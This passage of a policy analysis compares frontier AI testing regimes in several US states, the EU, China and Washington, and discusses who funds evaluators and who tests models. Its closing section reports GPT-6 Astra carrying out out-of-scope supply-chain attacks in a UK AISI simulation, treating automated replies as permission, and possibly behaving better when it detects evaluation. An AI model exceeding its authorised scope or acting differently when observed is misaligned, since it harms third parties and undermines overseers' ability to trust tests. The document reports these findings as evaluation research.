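Victims would bear some of the cost of this arrangement, since they could not sue a protected developer for a customer's misuse even if the private body had audited the developer badly. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection, for example to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then have more to lose from a major disaster but less reason to join the scheme.

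Another option would be to keep several private bodies but let the commission assign developers to them, much as the Senate's 2010 plan would have assigned credit-rating agencies.

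## Who sets the standards for testing frontier AI before release

Ball's proposal would let licensed private bodies write the standards for frontier AI. US state laws passed so far mostly leave this to the developers. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but none sets a pass mark that a model must reach before release. The EU imposes general duties and relies on a code of practice for much of the detail. China has a numerical pass mark, though it mainly covers the content of chatbot responses. The US federal government depends largely on voluntary agreements.

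### SB 53 and the developer's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must describe the capability thresholds at which the developer will act, the safeguards it will use and the role of outside assessors. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

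The law sets neither the thresholds nor the tests. Suppose two developers give their models the same 100 hacking tasks. One developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model completes 20 of them, and the other's requires them if it completes 50. A model that completes 35 would need the safeguards at the first developer but not at the second, and both developers would be obeying the law.

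The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text of the bill published by the California Legislature. A developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can therefore act against a developer that ignores its thresholds but has little basis for acting against one that sets them too high.

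### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

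Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to a summary of a blog post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, who describes them as compliance audits.

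The developer still writes and annually updates the framework it has to follow. An auditor might find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that promised too few tests could still pass the audit. A yearly audit is also a poor check on any particular release, because a company that releases a new model every two months could have five or six on the market before the auditor looks at the first.

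### Auditors who propose their own tests

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI laws without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a business relationship would likely impair their objectivity. The state can remove auditors from the registry for violations and refer their cases to the attorney general.

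The other law, SB 813 (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), creates a more select group called independent verification organisations. An auditor that wants this status must show California's Government Operations Agency its expertise in assessing AI risks and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. When the agency develops its criteria, it must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency approves the organisations but does not write a test that they must all use.

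An earlier version of the bill would have given the state a larger role. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and provided for audits against both state law and an "advanced safety standard." The final law has no commission.

SB 813 also does not require a developer to hire a verification organisation, but it offers a modest incentive to do so. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law-firm briefing on Mondaq calls this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This is far less protection from lawsuits than Ball proposed, which gives developers less reason to seek an audit but also means that a bad audit would do less damage to a victim's case.

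Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and to complete the registry by 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in 2029, because a governor's order cannot change the date in a statute.

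### California considers writing the standard itself

The order also asked state officials and outside experts whether California needed stronger laws. Their report came out in November, after AI agents had repeatedly broken into outside computer systems. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report's main recommendation is that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent testing should be compulsory throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

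Under California's plan, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts, co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*, which also has the government set the goals and licensed private bodies work out how to check them. The plan differs from her earlier scheme in who chooses the auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts want California to consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies would no longer pick their own auditors.

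Dividing the work this way would still leave important decisions to the verifier. Suppose the state's standard is that a model must not give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. The verifier would have to decide which laboratory tasks to test, how much training the "novice" has and how large an improvement counts as substantial. If the state never reviewed those choices, the verifier would largely decide how much risk is acceptable, as technical committees can do with EU product standards.

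Under the report's proposal, officials could also order a model shut down immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. California does not currently have this power. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain models to be able to shut them down fully (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

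None of the recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills based on them from 7 December 2026, but Newsom is about to leave office, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign any that pass.

### The EU: general duties and a code of practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which the Act does not specify. The developer must also try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks it finds.

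Some of the standards come from a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, and the Commission endorsed the code in August 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most of the large Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

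That chapter is more specific than the American state laws. It names four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires the developer to have independent evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff, unless the model is at least about as safe as one that has already satisfied the code, or the developer started looking early and could not find anyone qualified.

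Each signatory nevertheless defines its own risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The Commission does not approve models before release, so the developer makes the first judgement about acceptable risk. The Commission can overrule that judgement, and it has powers that the American states lack. If a developer's information is inadequate, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August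 2026.

### China: a numerical pass mark

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and file with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice the filing works like a licence, because the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can refuse it. The rules do not cover models that companies use only internally.

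A national standards committee, which includes experts from technology companies, writes the technical standard. A company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as political subversion, discrimination and privacy breaches. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The regulator's local offices run their own tests before the national office decides.

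This is the clearest pass mark in any of these regimes, but it would be a poor one for catastrophic risks. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions will pass the 1,000-question test about 99% of the time. If the model also had an 8% chance of answering each request for dangerous instructions, a user who asked 20 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.92²⁰, assuming independent attempts). The authorities may tolerate offensive remarks at that rate, but it would be unacceptable for instructions on making a nerve agent.

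### Washington: agreements and bills

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, part of the US Commerce Department, test their models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to forbid a release.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam lists the accord and a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

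Critics disagree about how much the administration intervenes. Newsom, who may run for president, says that Trump leaves regulation to the companies. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that also wants stricter rules, claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* does not identify the releases. If ARI is right, the administration can already block releases in practice, and developers have no published standard they can follow to avoid being blocked.

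Several bills in Congress would create formal requirements. The best known is the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). It had not become law by late November, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

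The table compares the regimes that governments have adopted so far. It leaves out the FRONTIER Act and California's November recommendations.

| Regime | Who writes the standard? | Is testing or an audit compulsory? | Who judges the result? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer, in its own framework | Risk assessment under that framework, but no outside audit | Developer; attorney general can sue over violations | Developer |
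| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organisations propose their methods | No | Auditor | No new power |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer, in its own framework | Risk assessment under that framework, but no outside audit | Developer, under a state office | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, in its own framework | Outside audit every year from 2028 | Independent auditor, for compliance | Developer |
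| EU AI Act and code | EU legislators, with detail from the code and risk tiers from the developer | Evaluation for all; outside evaluation for most signatories' models | Developer first, then the Commission | Developer; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China | State standards committee | Yes, for services to the public | Company, then the internet regulator | Internet regulator |
| US federal agreements and accord | No binding standard | No | Developer; the Commerce Department's centre reports on its own tests | Developer, though ARI says the administration blocks some releases |

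### What would count as a sufficient test?

People disagree about who should write the standard partly because they disagree about how much anyone knows about testing these models. A brake test shows whether a car stops within a certain distance. An evaluator can show that a frontier model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The evaluator may have given the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently from how it would in use.

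If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 in a million similar requests. More attempts would reduce this upper limit, but only for the kinds of request that the evaluator thought to try.

Even if researchers knew exactly how a 0.3% failure rate would affect public safety, a government would still have to decide whether to accept it.

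Opponents of California's auditing laws argued for waiting because there were no agreed tests. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional framework. She warned that a registry would encourage audits of doubtful quality. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, also opposed the bill.

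Bennett seems right that nobody knows what a sufficient test is, but that applies just as much to developers, who already decide whether their own tests are good enough. It is a reason to distrust a clean result from either the state or a developer. It also supports some kinds of state rule better than others. Officials may be unable to specify a test that proves a model safe, but they can require a developer to test the version it will release, use capable attackers and report failed tests as well as successful ones.

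### Government standards and government examiners

ARI's blueprint gives the federal government the lead. Its rules would apply to developers that have begun training a model intended to use at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would still write its own framework, but the framework would have to meet minimum federal standards in five areas: chemical, biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy (including loss of control). The standards would cover models used only within the company as well as those it releases.

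The blueprint separates whether a developer follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance, from whether the framework is good enough, which it calls adequacy. Most of the state laws treat these as one question. Government examiners would check both at first. If enough qualified private verifiers later emerged, they could take over part of the compliance work, but the government would never delegate judging adequacy.

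The argument for having public bodies lead in other industries also applies here, because deciding whether testing is adequate involves a choice about acceptable risk. Regulators would not need to know what a sufficient test is before starting. They could base the first minimum standard on the best practices developers already use, then raise it as they learn more. ARI says existing practice should inform the standards but not limit them.

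The blueprint's promise that standards will never become weaker could be harder to keep. A regulator might require a model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests on one test, and researchers might then find that the test misses the most effective attacks. On a harder test, the same model might refuse only 90%. A 90% pass mark on the new test would look weaker, though it could be stricter. ARI would allow looser technical requirements as long as the public's margin of safety does not shrink, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that margin across different tests.

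ARI also accepts that standards will sometimes miss a new danger. Senior officials could then halt a model's development or release immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. California's plan also provides for judicial review, but leaves it to the developer to seek an injunction against the order. When the evidence is thin, the side that has to persuade the judge is more likely to lose.

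### Leaving room for developers and verifiers

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the reasoning behind SB 53. It argues that a government that acts too early may lock in ineffective rules, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

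This approach requires the least of a regulator that does not know what a good test looks like. If five developers publish five methods, outsiders can compare them and see which one gave warning of later incidents. But the developers choose what to measure, and they will produce no evidence about a danger none of them tests for. The public also bears the risk while everyone learns which tests work. Ziosi and colleagues agree that California should go beyond SB 53, with stronger arrangements for evaluating models and reporting incidents.

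SB 813 instead has several verification organisations write the tests. They may find more weaknesses than a single government team, particularly if they specialise in different risks. But the state still has to decide which of their methods are good enough to approve. And because developers can choose among the organisations, the one with the easiest acceptable test may attract the most customers. ARI's blueprint would limit this by having the government assign at least one of the examiners in each area of risk once private verifiers took over most of the work.

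### Capture and barriers to entry

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, worries about who will gain from the new standards. According to Broadband Breakfast, a September paper co-written by Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, warns of capture and "regulatory moats". Capture happens when the people meant to check an industry start serving it. A regulatory moat is a rule that established companies can meet more easily than newcomers.

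Nobody can currently prove that a test is sufficient, so a regulator without independent evidence will tend to ask what the leading companies do and treat that as reasonable practice. Those companies might, for example, persuade the regulator to require constant monitoring of users for signs of misuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but one that publishes the model for others to download cannot. The rule might be justified, since a downloaded model is also harder to recall. But the established companies would benefit from it even if another safeguard worked as well.

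Size thresholds reduce this problem by exempting small firms. SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, and ARI's blueprint bases its thresholds on computing power and spending. Thresholds do not help a new competitor that has just grown large enough to be covered. Having engineers from rival companies in California's working groups should make it harder for one company to write a rule that suits only itself, but the rivals may still agree on a test they can all already pass.

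CDT also points out that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may overlook harm to civil rights. The same is true of much of the legislation, including SB 53. A model could pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still discriminate against job applicants. A frontier AI standard need not cover everything, since other laws can deal with discrimination. But a developer should not be able to present passing tests for one set of risks as proof that its model is safe in general.

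Bogen also objects that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as she told The Deep View, a technology newsletter. This objection would apply even to an excellent test. Under SB 53, for example, an evaluator who found a dangerous ability the day before release could tell the developer, but the release could go ahead unless the developer's own framework called for a delay.

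## Who pays for testing frontier AI before release

If California adopts its experts' plan, officials could choose who evaluates each frontier model, but someone would still have to pay the evaluator. Taxpayers, donors and developers currently fund evaluations, and developers also let evaluators use their models free of charge. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A month later, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators.

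### Taxpayers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. The UK's science department plans to give it £66 million for 2025-26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The department describes this as enough to maintain current operations, but if the institute's costs rise by 3% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy only what £55 million bought in 2026-27. The institute also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, so its budget may understate what taxpayers provide.

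The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its budget is uncertain because published figures differ. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, gives $15 million and cites the Institute for Progress, another think tank. Neither explains the difference. The larger figure might also include spending by the centre's parent institute, but this is a guess. Even $15 million would be less than a fifth of the UK institute's budget. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year.

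Public money also pays for some private expertise. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, gets a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Under the contract, it helps the office work out how to assess loss-of-control risks. METR also lists UK AISI among its supporters.

### Donors and paying clients

METR gets most of its money from donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Its *Why donate?* says it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. An earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes s quick takes*, would have allowed donations from these employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

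Other non-profit evaluators have set different limits on money from developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to charge developers for evaluations if it discloses the payment, but it had not charged any by November 2026. It also accepts donations from developers' employees. In 2025, Anthropic staff provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI staff 6%. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

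| Evaluator | Developers' payment for evaluations | Donations from developers' staff | Free use of models or computing credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Transluce | Allows with disclosure, but none so far | Accepts, and publishes the share of revenue | Allows with disclosure |
| AVERI | Refuses | Refuses executives' money | Accepts |

Some donations are larger than CAISSI's budget. Epoch AI's *support us* page lists a $22.7 million gift in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Epoch AI does much besides testing models, and the gift may have to last several years, but it still shows how much the American testing system depends on a few philanthropists.

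Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that has published a standard for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. He argues that the evaluators' donors, board members and staff have close ties to the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and overlooks evaluators' recent employment and pending job offers.

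Not all of these ties favour the developer. A donor who owns shares in a developer gains from a report that finds no problems, but a donor who gives because he is afraid of AI may be more impressed by an alarming report.

Commercial evaluators rely on developers more directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic is working with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A firm of Accenture's size could easily survive losing one evaluation contract, but it might want to sell the developer other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

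### Free access as payment in kind

Developers usually charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A long series of tests can use many tokens. METR says developers give it "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. AVERI accepts credits from six companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Whether free tokens count as payment depends on what the evaluator does with them. A developer that waives the charge while an evaluator tests its model is supplying what the test requires, not paying the evaluator. METR said in an earlier fundraising post that several developers also gave it free access for research when it was not evaluating anything. If an evaluator would otherwise have bought $1 million of tokens for that research, free access is worth as much to it as a $1 million donation.

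Free model access is unusually cheap for a developer to provide, because the developer pays only the cost of running the model, while the evaluator would have to pay full price for it. An evaluator that accepts no cash from developers could therefore still lose a valuable benefit by annoying one.

Disclosure helps only partly. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose when it has used free credits, but not how much they were worth. A better remedy is for someone else to pay for the computing. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for this purpose.

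### What the new laws require

Under Illinois's audit law, developers will presumably choose and pay the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues report that the auditor must be "financially independent" of frontier companies. A strict reading would rule out any auditor that depends on developers' fees, and few private firms could then do the work. The law may only bar the auditor from owning shares in the developer or having other business with it.

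In California, a developer that wants an audit will hire its own auditor, but AB 1405 limits who may do the work. According to Mondaq, auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. For example, an engineer who ran a developer's cybersecurity tests until March could not audit those tests the following January but could in April. Under SB 813, verification organisations must report every year on any funding sources that bear on their independence.

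Longer cooling-off periods would make auditors more independent but harder to find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and 47 co-authors, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods, public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on selling other services to an audited company. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months by verification organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Developers would pay these organisations, which Sexton warns could become "rubber stamps for industry if designed poorly". The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the same sponsors released in June 2026, would also protect the organisations from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection makes L smaller in the earlier model of the inspector's choice, because a careless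 verifier has less to lose.

Kalkar and colleagues list eight enacted or proposed American measures on AI auditors and verifiers, and their summary mentions no levy on developers for any of them. The EU's code of practice also leaves each developer to find its own outside evaluators.

### Should developers pay?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended a task force on how to fund third-party audits of AI. The cost would have to fall on developers, the wider industry or taxpayers. The "polluter pays" argument for charging developers is that they create the risk and profit from releasing the model.

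Large developers can also afford to pay for testing. Estimates collected by Stein and colleagues suggest that a thorough audit of one model takes 23 to 220 person-months. If each person-month costs $25,000, the audit costs about $0.6 million to $5.5 million. The higher figure is about 1% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that California's main duties cover.

The case for making developers pay is weaker for research into new tests. A better way to detect dangerous biological knowledge would help governments and developers everywhere, and a company has little reason to pay for something its rivals can use free. Taxpayers or donors could reasonably fund that research while each developer pays for tests of its own models.

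A developer can pay for testing without gaining any control over the evaluator. The experiment with people playing auditors suggests that who chooses the inspector matters more than who pays. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. Brundage has suggested a similar rule, under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research.

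### Four ways to keep payment from buying influence

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy into a common fund | Developers, by a formula | The fund | Large contributors may gain influence over the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer being tested | The regulator | There may be few qualified evaluators to assign |
| Long fixed term | The developer being tested | The developer, at the start of each term | The evaluator may become lenient before renewal |
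| Public budget | Taxpayers | The government | Politicians may cut the budget or interfere |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million, more than three times the higher estimate of CAISSI's budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to rotate between companies.

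Their formula could produce arbitrary results. A company that builds its own data centres has a lot of capital spending, but one that rents computers may have very little, even if it trains an equally dangerous model. Charging by the computing used for training would avoid this, but it would give developers a reason to understate their use. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. That might be faster than passing a new law, but companies could leave a voluntary fund if they disliked its evaluators.

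A fixed term is simpler because it needs no new institution. If a developer hires an evaluator for five years and cannot dismiss her for an unfavourable report, she can be strict for most of that time without risking her job. She also has time to learn how the company works. But she may become more lenient in the fifth year, when she wants another contract. A ban on renewal would remove that incentive, although she might still hope for a job at the company.

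Public funding frees the evaluator from depending on the developer for money but exposes it to political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Some critics fear that it could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more money. A law that protected the centre's budget for several years and required it to publish its findings would make interference harder, but Congress could repeal it.

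### An evaluator with five clients

Suppose an evaluator has five clients, each a frontier developer that pays it $2 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the evaluator loses a fifth of its $10 million income and may have to dismiss a fifth of its staff. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points, giving one when the findings warrant it costs the evaluator an expected $500,000 a year.

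Suppose there are five such evaluators, and the five developers each pay $10 million into a common fund instead of paying evaluators directly. The fund gives each evaluator $10 million and decides which models each one tests. A developer can no longer punish a strict evaluator by moving its $2 million elsewhere.

If the fund is voluntary, however, a developer can still leave. The fund would then fall from $50 million to $40 million, and each of the five evaluators would again lose $2 million. The developer could not single out the strict evaluator, but it could threaten all five. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their money.

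The fund would also replace five payers with one, so an evaluator it dropped would lose all its income, instead of the one-fifth it would lose now if a client left. If developers controlled the fund's board, evaluators could be less independent than before. Developers could advise the board on technical matters, but they should have no vote on which evaluators it hires.

### Would assignment and pooling work for AI?

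Gujarat's scheme covered hundreds of plants, so no single plant mattered much to it. In the example above, each developer provides a fifth of the money. The regulator can require payment by law, but it will still deal with the same five companies every year, and each will have a strong reason to lobby for changes to the fund.

The shortage of evaluators may be a bigger problem. CNBC describes the sector as a handful of small groups. If only two of them can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the fund cannot easily drop one for careless work, because it would lose half its capacity for that kind of testing. The fund may have to pay to train more evaluators before it can threaten to drop any.

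The fund would also struggle to tell which evaluators were careless. A second evaluator can repeat a test and confirm that the first reported the results honestly, but not whether both missed a dangerous ability. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The fund therefore could not safely copy the researchers in Gujarat, who paid bonuses for accuracy.

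One partial substitute is to test the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories. The fund could, for example, give evaluators a model in which researchers had hidden a dangerous ability and see who finds it. This would identify evaluators who lack skill or make too little effort, though a planted ability may be easier to find than one that nobody expected. An evaluator who recognised the test might also work harder than usual.

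Even if the fund solved these problems, developers would still control access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access. UK AISI also relies on collaboration with developers for access to models before release, even though taxpayers fund it.

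The evaluator's loss when a developer refuses access depends partly on how the fund pays. If the fund pays for each completed evaluation, the evaluator still loses $2 million. A fixed yearly payment would protect the evaluator's income, but the model would remain untested.

Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitration body order a developer to provide access. They would also let evaluators report that they lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not get a clean result by withholding information. Such a report would put little pressure on a developer that could release the model anyway, but much more if the law required a completed evaluation before release.

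## Who tests frontier AI before release

Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them, so the developer's own staff always test it first. Government institutes, non-profits and companies then test some models, mostly under voluntary agreements. A few outsiders now work inside the developers. In the United States and Britain, the developer normally decides whether to release the model, whatever these testers find.

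| Tester | Who picks the tests? | Access and time | Who judges the results? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Developer | Everything, throughout training | Developer | Developer |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | Early access by agreement, sometimes with filters off; a few days to several weeks | UK AISI | UK AISI |
| CAISSI | CAISSI | Early access by agreement | CAISSI | CAISSI, but it has stopped |
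| METR, testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Two versions of the model and its raw reasoning | METR | METR, after OpenAI's review |
| Apollo Research, embedded in OpenAI | Apollo, on four agreed claims | Internal records and staff, for four months | Apollo | Apollo, with redactions |

### The developer's own staff

A developer's staff can test a model during training, fix the problems they find and test it again. Outsiders who get a nearly finished model a few weeks before launch cannot do this. In August 2026, after preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its risk framework. It tightened security around the model while development continued.

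The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, describes two stages of testing. The developer first checks whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer therefore chooses the tests and judges the results for a model it will profit from releasing.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The card describes Astra as better than its predecessor, Sol, at staying within the limits of a task. The evidence includes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra (about one per 1,600 tasks) and 73 by Sol (about one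 per 740).

But Transformer, an AI news site, points out that the same system card describes Astra as much harder to monitor than earlier models and remarkably aware of being evaluated. Some of the improvement could therefore come from Astra behaving better when it detects a test. OpenAI disclosed both findings but also decided how much weight to give each.

### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI chooses its own tests. Its 2024 paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three planned levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they reveal something worrying, staff spend one to two weeks on tests designed for that model. The most serious cases require several weeks of work with specialists and sometimes human volunteers. Even then, the institute thought the science was too immature to certify a model as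 safe.

Before OpenAI released Astra, AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise. AISI ran the exercise in a simulation, so the model could not affect real systems, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It then counted the runs in which the model went outside the exercise's limits by completing a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's programs depend on.

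According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside that scope.

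The test design may explain some of the attacks. Astra often requested permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused. But Astra sometimes went ahead even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, and the two older models never requested permission.

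The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model may attack more freely if it believes its targets are imaginary, or less if it suspects a safety test.

AISI and OpenAI ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more than four times as often as Sol, but in OpenAI's it received half as many flags. Both results could be right, because OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work, while AISI imitated the conditions of earlier incidents. Someone who saw only OpenAI's comparison would have concluded that Astra was safer overall.

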